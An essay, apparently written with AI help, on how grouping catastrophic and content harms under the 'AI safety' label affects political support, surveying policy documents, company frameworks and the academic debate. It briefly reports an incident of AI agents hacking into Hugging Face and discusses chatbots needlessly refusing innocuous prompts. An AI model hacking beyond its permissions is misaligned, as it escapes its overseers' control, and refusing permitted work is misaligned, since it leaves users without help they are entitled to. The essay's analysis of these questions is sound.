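# How grouping catastrophic and content harms under one "AI safety" label affects public and political support

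## What the "AI safety" label covers

"AI safety" commonly refers to the research, company practices and public policies that aim to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It covers two rather different goals. One is to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage, either because someone misuses it (to build a biological weapon, for example) or because people lose control of it. The other is to limit content-policy harm, the harm caused by what a model says or depicts, through developers' rules on permitted output. Official documents from 2023 and 2024 use the term for both goals, and people who worry about catastrophes disagree about whether this has helped or hurt them.

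A chatbot might refuse to help a user make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, and an image generator might refuse to draw a cartoon that mocks a religious minority. The first request risks catastrophic harm and the second content harm, but the refusals look much the same to users, and the engineering behind them overlaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that many systems restrict their output and that users get around the restrictions with cleverly worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. NIST treats this as a problem for weapons information, hateful speech and abusive images alike.

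### The two refusals compared

The pathogen case could cause far greater harm than the cartoon. An attack could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo it. The cartoon insults people, and although NIST acknowledges that hateful output may help fuel later violence, a single picture would make at most a small contribution.

Content harms are much better documented than catastrophic ones, since anyone can collect offensive pictures made by AI. In May 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House, called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" in its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), relying on testimony from two computer scientists. That July, NIST summarized recent studies as showing that language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. Models have become far more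 capable since then, so neither judgment works as an estimate for 2026. Both help explain why a sceptic in 2024 could complain that the graver harm was also the less documented one.

People's values differ much more over the cartoon than over the pathogen. Hardly anyone wants a stranger to get help creating a plague, so the disagreement is about how likely that is and how burdensome the precautions are. With the cartoon, people disagree about whether refusing the request prevents harm or is itself harmful. Better data could settle much of the argument about the pathogen, but probably little of the one about the cartoon.

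The law also treats these harms differently. Developing a biological weapon is a crime in the United States, although NIST notes that much of the relevant knowledge is public. An insulting cartoon is almost always lawful there, while several other democracies punish some kinds of hateful expression. An American company that refuses to draw one therefore does more than US law requires.

The company sets the rules on both the cartoon and the pathogen, but the US government claimed a role only in the second. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report, among other things, the results of any tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to acquire. The order's section on safety has no such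 reporting requirement for insulting pictures.

### Four groups of content harm

The term "content-policy harms" can mislead because it covers such different harms. Splitting them into four groups helps when considering political support.

| Group | Example | Where NIST lists it | What people mostly argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely condemned content | Child sexual abuse images; intimate images of real people made without their consent | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | How to stop it |
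| Danger to the user | Advice on self-harm | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | How far a company should protect people from themselves |
| Offensive or hateful output | The cartoon mocking a religious minority | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Whether a refusal prevents harm or restricts speech |
| Bias in representation | Pictures of doctors that show few women | Harmful bias or homogenization | Which picture of society is the fair one |

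Nearly all parties want the widely condemned material stopped, and much of it is illegal. NIST adds that even abuse images showing no real child take up time investigators need to find real victims. Self-harm advice endangers the user, and NIST cites studies in which people confided mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful answers while in distress.

Most of the politically divisive content rules come from the other two groups. Bias in representation is the harder of the two to define. NIST reports that image generators underrepresent women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. Attempts to correct this can go wrong. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, by the journalist Albergotti (2024), recounts how Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black. NIST acknowledges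 in a footnote that harm is judged against a baseline, and that people disagree about whether a disparity between groups is a harm because they choose different baselines.

Unlike the division above, NIST's categories put self-harm advice and hateful speech in one entry. A parent who is furious that a chatbot coached a teenager toward suicide may still have no patience with rules on hateful speech. Any poll or bill that refers to "harmful content" in general combines the two. "AI safety" often also covers biased decisions, such as a bank's software rejecting sound loan applications, which rules on output would not fix.

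### Where the label came from

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the fear of AI catastrophe, which predates the "AI safety" label, to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that sufficiently capable machines might come to dominate people. Albergotti writes that for most of the decade before 2024, "AI safety" was a colloquial term among a small group concerned with largely theoretical catastrophes. Researchers on algorithmic bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields.

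Online companies, meanwhile, used the word "safety" in their own way. Their trust and safety teams handle abusive and illegal content, and social media firms began publishing safety pages to show that they cared about their users. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) reviews this history. Chatbots brought the two uses together, since one product could both give dangerous technical help and produce a slur. Albergotti describes "AI safety" after ChatGPT as an umbrella term for nearly every possible downside of automation, and reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team.

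Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti a different history. She said that academic researchers first mapped out the problem of safe algorithms, that trust and safety teams built on that work, and that the term had a broad meaning from the start. The British government then tried to narrow the meaning in 2023.

The two accounts may be about different things. Albergotti describes who used the phrase, and Nelson describes who did work that deserves the name. Neither counts how often the phrase was used, so the charge that one camp took the word from the other is weakly supported, whichever camp is accused. Wang avoids the question of ownership and treats "AI safety" as a boundary object, a term loose enough for groups with different definitions to cooperate under it. By early 2024, some people worried about extinction were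 already objecting to that looseness.

### The official lists of 2023 and 2024

Governments did not all use "AI safety" to mean the same thing in the autumn of 2023. On November 1, delegates from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to work together on "catastrophic" risks from the most advanced models (Chan and Lawless, *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, 2023). In London the same day, US Vice President Kamala Harris proposed a definition that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk". The examples in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included a pensioner removed from a health plan by a faulty algorithm, explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner, a wrongful imprisonment after biased facial recognition, and disinformation, none of which is a complaint about offensive speech.

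Executive Order 14110, issued two days earlier, covers less under safety than its reputation suggests. Of its eight guiding principles, the one on safety and security names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and adds labels for AI-made content. Equity and civil rights form a separate principle. The section that carries out the safety principle has a part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The next part covers watermarks, detection of synthetic content, and ways to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The safety heading therefore covers the pathogen and widely condemned content, but not the cartoon.

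The separation has one exception, in the order's definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. The definition includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among its examples of faults. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's notes to the US Code.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed, began with a mandate that varied across three announcements made the same week, none of which mentioned offensive output. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) had a longer list, starting with the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, followed by guidance for regulators on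 watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy, and it also expected the institute to help build a workforce. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), published a day later, invited outside partners to join in nine tasks, including developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, tools for authenticating digital content and criteria for workforce skills. The nine tasks don't include discrimination, though the notice lists "AI Fairness" among the kinds of expertise that partners could offer.

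In May 2024 the expert advisers on NAIAC declared that "AI safety is expansive", named bias and discrimination alongside CBRN catastrophes, and urged the institute not to concentrate on any single kind of risk. One of their examples is a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin. This bias can kill someone, which shows why fairness and physical safety are hard to separate cleanly.

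The cartoon entered the official lists through the safety section of the order, which had told NIST to write a companion guide on generative AI. The result, NIST AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 for voluntary use. NIST lists twelve risks in it:

1. CBRN information or capabilities
2. Confabulation (confident falsehoods)
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
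6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration (for example, relying too much on a system)
8. Information integrity
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration (untraceable parts from other suppliers)

NIST lists the risks alphabetically and does not rank them, so the weapons entry comes first only because of its spelling. NIST tags each risk with the qualities of trustworthy AI that it threatens. It applies the tag "Safe" to weapons, hateful content, abusive images and environmental impacts, but not to harmful bias. A footnote suggests one possible grouping by cause, in which weapons information and abusive images both count as misuse by humans, while bias counts as a technical fault. Loss of human control is absent because NIST left out risks that it considered speculative. The executive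 order had included it by counting a model that could evade human oversight through deception as a dangerous "dual-use" model.

### How companies use the word

The most systematic study of company usage is by De and colleagues, who analyzed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took 25 relevant results per company, and finished collecting by July 2025. The documents were 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a shared set of codes by reading samples separately and comparing notes, and one of them then coded all the documents. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how the wording of a text supports somebody's claim to power.

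They found that "safety" in these documents covers risks ranging from toxicity and bias to bioweapons and AI acting against its designers' intent. The companies say they share responsibility with users and governments, but are vague about who is accountable for actual damage. The companies also often draw comparisons with dangerous industries, likening their tests to the monitoring of nuclear plants and the test flights of new aircraft.

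Some of that breadth comes from the study's design, because the researchers started from a broad idea of safety and included texts that never use the word. They also say that their readings are interpretive and cannot be generalized. The study is decent evidence that leading companies discuss both kinds of harm using the same vocabulary, but it has no data on how readers interpret this.

The same companies separate the two kinds of harm in their working rules. A usage policy, such as Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, governs what users may ask for, while a catastrophic-risk framework governs how the developer handles the model. Anthropic's framework has "Red Line Capabilities" and a scale of AI Safety Levels. Its tests measure whether a model would significantly help experts or novices create CBRN threats, or could design worse ones. The cartoon falls only under the usage policy,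 but the pathogen request falls under both documents, because the policy forbids it and the framework bears on how strong the safeguards behind the refusal have to be.

Anthropic has also worried publicly about spillover, in which hostility to one part of a bundle transfers to another. In a passage that De and colleagues quote, the company wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to catastrophic risk prevention is "a link forming" between necessary regulation and "burdensome or illogical rules". This is a prediction by an interested party, and it concerns regulation in general, not cartoons.

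The meaning of "AI safety" has kept broadening outside the companies. POLITICO Pro's *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), which announces a July briefing, calls the term a "political Rorschach test" that can mean guarding against existential threats, protecting children and workers, defending national security, or even avoiding rules that slow innovation.

### Support and legitimacy

Spillover would damage both support for particular policies and legitimacy, the belief that a body or an agenda has a rightful claim to authority, money or obedience. Legitimacy is distinct from agreement with any single decision. Someone can think the refusal to draw the cartoon was silly and still accept that the company may set such rules. It is also possible to want every pathogen request blocked but regard a government safety institute as a partisan project that deserves no budget. People working on catastrophic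 risk have most reason to fear that a shared label will encourage this second attitude, which a poll question about blocking bioweapons would not detect.

It also matters whose support is being measured. The public expresses support in polls and votes, often without having thought much about the subject. Politicians control statutes, budgets and appointments, and may abolish an agency whose work most voters like. Fellow experts decide whether to join a field, cite its work, or vouch for it in a hearing. The same definition can affect these groups in opposite ways. A broad one that wins over the academics on an advisory committee could lose votes in a legislature, so a finding about one group is weak evidence about the others.

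De and colleagues follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining authority as legitimate power that others accept, whether because of tradition, a leader's charisma or legal rules. A company cannot secure that acceptance through its own documents. OpenAI can name a retired general as a consultant to its safety committee, and Anthropic can appoint a security expert to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but these appointments give the companies authority only if the people they are meant to impress accept it.

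## The case for separate names

Some people who want to break up the "AI safety" label think only preventing catastrophe deserves to be called safety. They fear that fights over refusals like the cartoon will reduce support for blocking the pathogen. Others, who study present-day harms such as discrimination and surveillance, think talk of catastrophe is mostly hype and don't want their work associated with it. They also fear that a safety agenda, however broad, will turn political questions into engineering ones.

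### Fears for work on catastrophes

In March 2024, soon after Gemini's images of Black founding fathers made news, Albergotti collected several versions of the catastrophe camp's fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, gave him a mostly nonpolitical reason for separate names. He said it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently, so keeping AI from killing everyone should have a different name from getting banks to make fair loans with it. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). He wanted people to name whatever worried them, such as deepfakes or open-source models, and guessed that the word "safety" was near its peak and that other adjectives would soon replace it.

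Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund who often criticizes how big technology companies moderate content, called the confusion of terms purposeful. He said it benefits people who are preoccupied with diversity and good at navigating bureaucracies. His example was whether enough women in headscarves appear in pictures of auto mechanics, which he thought was obviously a different issue from the survival of civilization.

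Albergotti argues by comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, ensure that companies' products were safe and cut carbon emissions. No single agency, he says, could handle a similar range of AI problems. He adds that making the same people responsible for preventing bioweapons and ensuring diverse images exposes the work to toxic politics and makes it less likely to succeed.

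Overload and hostility are separate complaints, though, and only the one about hostility has much to do with the name. Americans already use "safety" for workplaces, aircraft and toys, and a different agency looks after each, so a shared word needn't overload anyone. On hostility, Albergotti has predictions from worried people but no example of lost support. Solana is even a small counterexample: he plainly dislikes content rules, yet he has no trouble telling them apart from existential risk and doesn't hold one against the other. (Alondra Nelson replied in the same article that the added issues have some bipartisan support.)

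Yudkowsky's reason would hold even if hostility never spread. In a November 2020 forum post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar case, treating "existential safety" as a separate technical goal. He thought it deserved direct attention, without being confused with the safety of self-driving cars. He also wanted to keep "AI safety" as a broad principle that people could form alliances around. On this view, clearer thinking requires an additional name, but the old one can stay in use.

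### The 2022 forum debate

The fullest version of the argument about hostility comes from Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, written before ChatGPT and posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. Yitz, who has a background in public relations, was annoyed that image generators refused innocuous prompts and that OpenAI banned making photorealistic faces with DALL-E, which it said was to minimize risk. Yitz suspected that companies were mainly protecting themselves from liability. Yitz argued that outsiders who noticed this would dismiss the whole field, including the people trying to prevent extinction, and that potential collaborators in the open-source movement would become opponents.

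Yitz suggested that companies should admit when a rule exists because of liability, and should keep unwanted material out of the training data where possible, because users resent that less than a visible refusal. Yitz also suggested that researchers use different terms for reducing bias and for preventing extinction. A footnote makes an exception for most blocking of child pornography and other blatantly illegal material, which Yitz expected few people to resent.

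As evidence, Yitz offered five tweets, picked roughly at random from a search for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Commenters quickly objected. ChristianKl pointed out that none had reached 1,000 likes, and another commenter claimed they could find two opposing tweets for each. niplav defended the exercise by comparing hostile tweets to a barometer, which can help predict a storm even if you don't care how it works. That defense has some merit, but five tweets are a poor indicator.

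Other replies accepted that people were confused but disagreed about what to do. Ben Pace thought the forum's members should ignore Twitter, since they hadn't written OpenAI's press releases and would only waste their reputation in a popularity contest. Raemon believed that the field's use of "safety" had accidentally overlapped with that of trust and safety teams, and suggested that people worried about extinction find another term. Paul Tiplady argued that companies were going to filter their models' output anyway, because journalists had harshly criticized companies whose models produced racist text. If Tiplady is right, changing the name would not stop the refusals and could at most change what users blame for them.

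ChristianKl also doubted that the two kinds of work were so separate, since teaching a model not to produce pornography might yield lessons about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Another commenter had heard the same argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Rudi C answered that researchers could learn those lessons without forcing the filters on users.

The people to worry about are those who know the name "AI safety" and little else, such as a legislator who has seen it in two headlines, one of them about the founding fathers. Daniel Paleka raised the most awkward objection when he asked which people whose opinions will matter understand both kinds of safety, dislike the content rules, sympathize with the work on extinction, and still conflate the two. Nobody in the thread named any, but his test is too strict, because someone who understands both kinds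 is unlikely to conflate them.

### Association and dilution

Yitz's argument relies on two mechanisms, association and dilution. In association, people's dislike of a content rule spreads to whatever else goes by the same name. In dilution, trivial refusals make people take serious warnings less seriously. Each mechanism depends on several assumptions, all of which researchers could test.

| Mechanism | What has to happen | What researchers would have to observe |
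|---|---|---|
| Association | Users blame "AI safety" for refusals | Asked why a chatbot refused the cartoon, many bring up "AI safety" unprompted, instead of lawyers or the company's politics |
| Association | They put work on catastrophes under the same heading | They assume that the people behind the cartoon rule also work on pathogens |
| Association | Their dislike carries over | Support for pathogen safeguards, or for an agency in charge of them, falls further when the cartoon refusal has a "safety" label than when it has a "content policy" label |
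| Dilution | Users read a refusal as a warning | They think the company considers the output dangerous |
| Dilution | They find the warning baseless | They rate the request as harmless |
| Dilution | They discount later warnings | Their estimate of the danger from AI-assisted bioweapons falls after a silly refusal labelled "safety", and falls less after the same refusal without the label |

Only the comparisons between labels show whether the name itself affects support. If support falls just as much when the company calls its rule a content policy, then the refusal caused the drop and a new name won't reverse it.

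The effect of association should depend on people's politics. Those who object to the cartoon rule would become less supportive of the rest of the agenda, and those who like it might become more supportive, so the net effect depends on the size of each group. Dilution should affect anyone who finds the refusals silly, on the left as well as the right. (Yitz expected queer and feminist work to be among the material most affected by filters on sexual content.) Association could make a safety institute lose legitimacy among people who still believe that bioweapons are a danger, whereas dilution would weaken that belief.

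Yitz describes dilution with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Critch and Krueger (2020) had already used the fable in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to warn that if people raise too many unreasonable concerns in the name of existential safety, others may come to see the whole subject as inflammatory. They meant false alarms about extinction and did not discuss chatbot refusals. Extending their point to the cartoon assumes that users hear a refusal as an alarm.

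That is sometimes plausible. Edward Pascal complained in the LessWrong thread that the image generator Midjourney would readily make gory pictures but would not accept Botticelli's *Venus*, and a user who runs into a rule like that can see at once that there is no real danger. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is closer to what Critch and Krueger had in mind. The company released GPT-2 in stages because of the risks, then released the stronger GPT-3 without a similar delay, and Yitz lists this among the things OpenAI was best known for on safety. Anyone who remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm has a reason to doubt the next warning, even if the field goes by a different name.

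Critch and Krueger also worried that existential safety could become politicized, with beliefs about it splitting along party lines, as had happened with climate change. Climate change became politicized without sharing a name with content rules, so a separate name would not guarantee that existential safety avoids this.

It's also unclear whether people worried about extinction could make a new name stick. Companies write their own refusal messages and can call them what they like. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a later blog post, David Krueger recalls that people promoted "existential safety" because "AI safety" had become too loose. When he wrote, "AI safety" was again the usual shorthand for existential safety, though it still covered much else. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited an association between safety and "wokeness", but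 he isn't sure how well this has worked, and he doesn't think the confusing term has harmed the discussion very much.

### Fears for work on present harms

Critics on the other side object to the safety label even when it covers their own concerns. Two weeks after Harris's speech in London, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research organization Data & Society, conceded in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that uniting both camps under "safe AI" was smart politics. But he objected to the remedies that come with it: standards, reporting requirements, and routine audits and tests. In his view, AI is profitable because of constant surveillance and because workers have lost power. An audit can find, for instance, that a system for monitoring warehouse workers treats them all equally, without anyone asking whether the company should be monitoring them like that.

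Chen's precedent comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promoted a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined it as freedom from lawless violence. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers turned to modernizing the police and checking whether officials followed procedure, which in her account helped fill America's prisons. This is a serious warning about narrow remedies but a weaker one about the word "safety", because reformers who had demanded "justice" might also have ended up with better police procedures.

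Emily Bender, a well-known critic of AI hype, objects more strongly to the term. In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, Bender (2024) attacks press coverage of a report, commissioned by the US government, that suggested possible jail time for publishing the inner workings of powerful models. She thinks the report misidentified the danger and ignored the taking of creative work, the exploitation of workers and the pollution of public information. Bender had also described an upbeat open letter from AI companies as the work of the "AI Safety" crowd, and many people wrote to tell her that safety people were not like that. Association can therefore also lead critics of the industry to blame safety researchers for corporate boosterism.

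Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the most developed recent version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, in which the public focuses on a simple villain instead of complicated social problems. They say this panic is unusual because the people spreading it run the companies that make the product. A chief executive who warns that AI could destroy civilization is also advertising how powerful it is. Meanwhile, disputes over electricity, water, labor and copyright turn into technical puzzles about alignment that only insiders seem qualified to solve.

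Luccioni and LaCroix cite, among other examples, an incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They complain that describing it as a "rogue agent" story presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of the technology. They have a point about responsibility, but people who fear loss of control had warned about agents doing this sort of thing, so the incident also makes those fears harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

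Safety engineers also have a claim to the word "safety." *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that loose use of "AI safety" has displaced the precise language engineers use for dangerous technology. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects to treating safety as the reliability of a model, because safety depends on the whole system of people and machines around the model.

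In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 94% of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics, and about 1% studied people. Only 11% mentioned AI harming people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. These findings support the charge that safety research is technical, but Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety that leaves most work on social bias to ethics, and they didn't count generic mentions of catastrophe as harm to people. Also, 69% of the ethics papers relied on automated metrics, so a change of label would not greatly reduce researchers' reliance on them.

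The two camps would also draw the dividing line in different places. Yudkowsky would separate extinction from bias. Chen objects to tests for bias and tests for bioweapons for the same reason, which is that both leave the company's business unchanged. The separate names Yudkowsky wants would therefore not resolve any of Chen's complaint.

### The distraction argument

Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. They have mostly said so in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument in a form that one can check. (Risto Uuk works at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, so this isn't a neutral referee.) Their version goes like this:

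1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
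3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks, so their prominence in AI debates probably comes from wealth and power they already had.

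On the claim that companies frame the debate around the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called Gemini's inaccurate pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which suggests that the company does not talk only about the future. On politicians, their main example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now dated, and Silva and Oduro cite 2025 announcements from the governors of California and New York as signs that policy has moved toward catastrophic risk.

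The second premise holds only if attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes two possibilities. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, more attention to extinction means less for discrimination. But alarm about extinction might instead interest people in AI's effects generally, and if enough of that interest reached discrimination, both causes would gain. Häggström, whose sympathies are with the safety side, calls this an empirical question, and the early studies he cites point more toward the second possibility. Swoboda and colleagues agree that attention isn't always zero-sum but allow that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from a dataset, for instance, could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but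 useless to someone worried about extinction.

They show that politicians and companies still give attention to present harms, but a critic can reply that they would otherwise have given more. The figures for conference papers are similarly ambiguous. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7% overall but fell to 4.2% at the mainstream technical conferences. Nobody can say what the ethics share there would have been without the boom in safety research. It also isn't obvious that work on extinction displaced work on ethics. By Silva and Oduro's count, only 28 safety papers were mainly about keeping untrusted AI under control, AI scheming against people, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, although worry about extinction may well have motivated many of the others.

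The reconstruction also leaves out the most important premise, how likely an AI catastrophe is. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, calling existential risk a "ghost story". If she's right, even a small diversion of money and attention is a waste, but some diversion may be justified if the risk is substantial. People who disagree about the risk will therefore still disagree about the distraction, even with perfect data on where attention goes. The argument is also about what people discuss, whatever they call it, so by itself it gives little support to changing the name.

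### Who widened the term, and why

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful" of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening any word used for work against extinction in order to kill that work. His explanation is right only if bias researchers broadened the "AI safety" label and did so as sabotage.

The scorn is real. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Nelson and Harris also pushed openly for a broader meaning of "AI safety". Nelson argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe includes dealing with risks to human rights and democracy, and Harris argued something similar in London. But both gave their reasons in public, those reasons were about including more people's problems, and Yudkowsky offered Albergotti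 no evidence of a hidden motive.

The timing also counts against Yudkowsky. Krueger, who belongs to the existential-risk community, says its members adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to gain legitimacy by adding respectable problems such as self-driving car crashes, and cites the well-known paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. If he is right, Yudkowsky's own side broadened the term before anyone could have broadened it against them. But this is one insider's memory, and it explains why the label covers self-driving cars better than why it covers the cartoon. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that people did not often count fairness as a safety problem, so bias must have become a common part of the label later. The accidental collision with trust and safety teams that Raemon described could account for much of that. Raemon also suspected that some newcomers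 were blurring the line out of confusion or political convenience, which is the closest the LessWrong thread comes to supporting Yudkowsky.

Critics such as Bender and Chen don't fit his theory, since they tell people to avoid the word "safety". If bias researchers had set out to take over the word, their papers should use it often. But Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety. They recorded vocabulary separately from whether a paper counted as safety or ethics, so their narrow definition doesn't explain the result. However, they covered only academic abstracts, where a campaign in Washington might not show up.

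Silva and Oduro want "AI safety" to have a broader meaning. They are at least as scornful of the AI safety movement as Yudkowsky would expect, and they endorse the view that it has intellectual roots in eugenics. But they object that safety researchers leave out harm to Black people, and they argue that AI cannot be safe until someone deals with that harm.

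## The case for one broad agenda

People who want "AI safety" to keep a broad meaning have an intellectual argument and a political one. The intellectual argument is that AI's harms have enough in common for a single field to study them. The political argument is that a movement that also deals with everyday harms will win more support for preventing catastrophes. Either argument could be right without the other. Someone could accept a single field but oppose ever putting catastrophic and content harms in the same bill, or find the field incoherent and still want the coalition.

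### The Safety Conception

The most thorough intellectual argument comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*. They defend a definition called the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Any kind of harm counts, including both bias and bioterrorism. The definition still excludes a good deal, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI could improve people's lives. Chen asked whether a company should be monitoring its warehouse workers at all, which is mostly a question about power, so even this definition might exclude part of his complaint.

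Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would accept the definition, but they see two trends that conflict with it. Many researchers and organizations reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems, which marginalizes bias and privacy. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems, estimating their likelihood and reducing them. This second view would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the training of large models.

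They then ask which definition would be best. They think a good one should explain why typical safety projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI does. They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods such as interpretability, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, have no special connection to catastrophe. They add that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the training text contained such things.

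To compare how well the definitions reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each following one definition. The broad community picks projects only by how much harm each is expected to prevent, while each of the others rules out some useful projects in advance. They also worry about gatekeeping, since two teams could run similar experiments on a current model and only the team that linked its results to future catastrophes would get credit for safety research.

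Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about what unites the field is persuasive, but their argument about reducing harm is much less so. It compares a broad community that always chooses the best project with two narrow communities that must each choose from a shorter list. Under those assumptions, the broad community will always do at least as well. Real communities, however, depend on funders and journals, and a narrow definition can protect work that a broad community would neglect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want experts on both kinds of harm to advise politicians, but they don't consider how voters would react to the "AI safety" label.

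They would probably reject Critch's compromise, which was to keep "AI safety" as a broad principle and treat "existential safety" as a separate goal. Their argument applies to any discipline that deals only with existential risk, whatever its name. They also want AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams.

### Whether safety was always broad

Nelson was also defending US policy when she claimed that the term was broad until the British narrowed it. She told Albergotti that the US government was consistent with that history when it counted teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers as safety issues.

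The evidence for Nelson's account of the history is mixed. Wang notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights took an idea of safety from conventional safety science and applied it to discrimination, among other harms. That was a year before the British announced their AI Safety Institute. But Nelson led the work on the Blueprint, so it mostly shows how she and her colleagues used the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with her about the definition but not about the history. They say the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their evidence is a single statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which influenced the field's early development, and that isn't enough to date the phrase. The two meanings may well have developed in different circles, and being older wouldn't make either one better.

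Nelson makes her more substantial argument in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, which she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published in *Science* in July 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their proposal as "sociotechnical" safety, which studies the risks of AI within the wider social systems it belongs to. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Nelson and Lazar think the usual technical agenda is not enough to settle what accountability the public needs from AI companies, or how to govern a technology that could transform society.

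Much of this concerns method, and someone who cared about the pathogen but not the cartoon could adopt it, for example by asking how companies that sell DNA check their customers. But the passage Albergotti quotes from the article also makes social justice part of safety. People vote for different parties partly because they disagree about what social justice requires, so this version of safety includes contested questions.

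In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the field's scope by reviewing published safety research. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will exclude researchers who have other reasons to work on safety, and mislead the public about what the field does. They also think people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general. Talk of catastrophe would then hurt everyday safety work, which is the reverse of the spillover Yitz feared.

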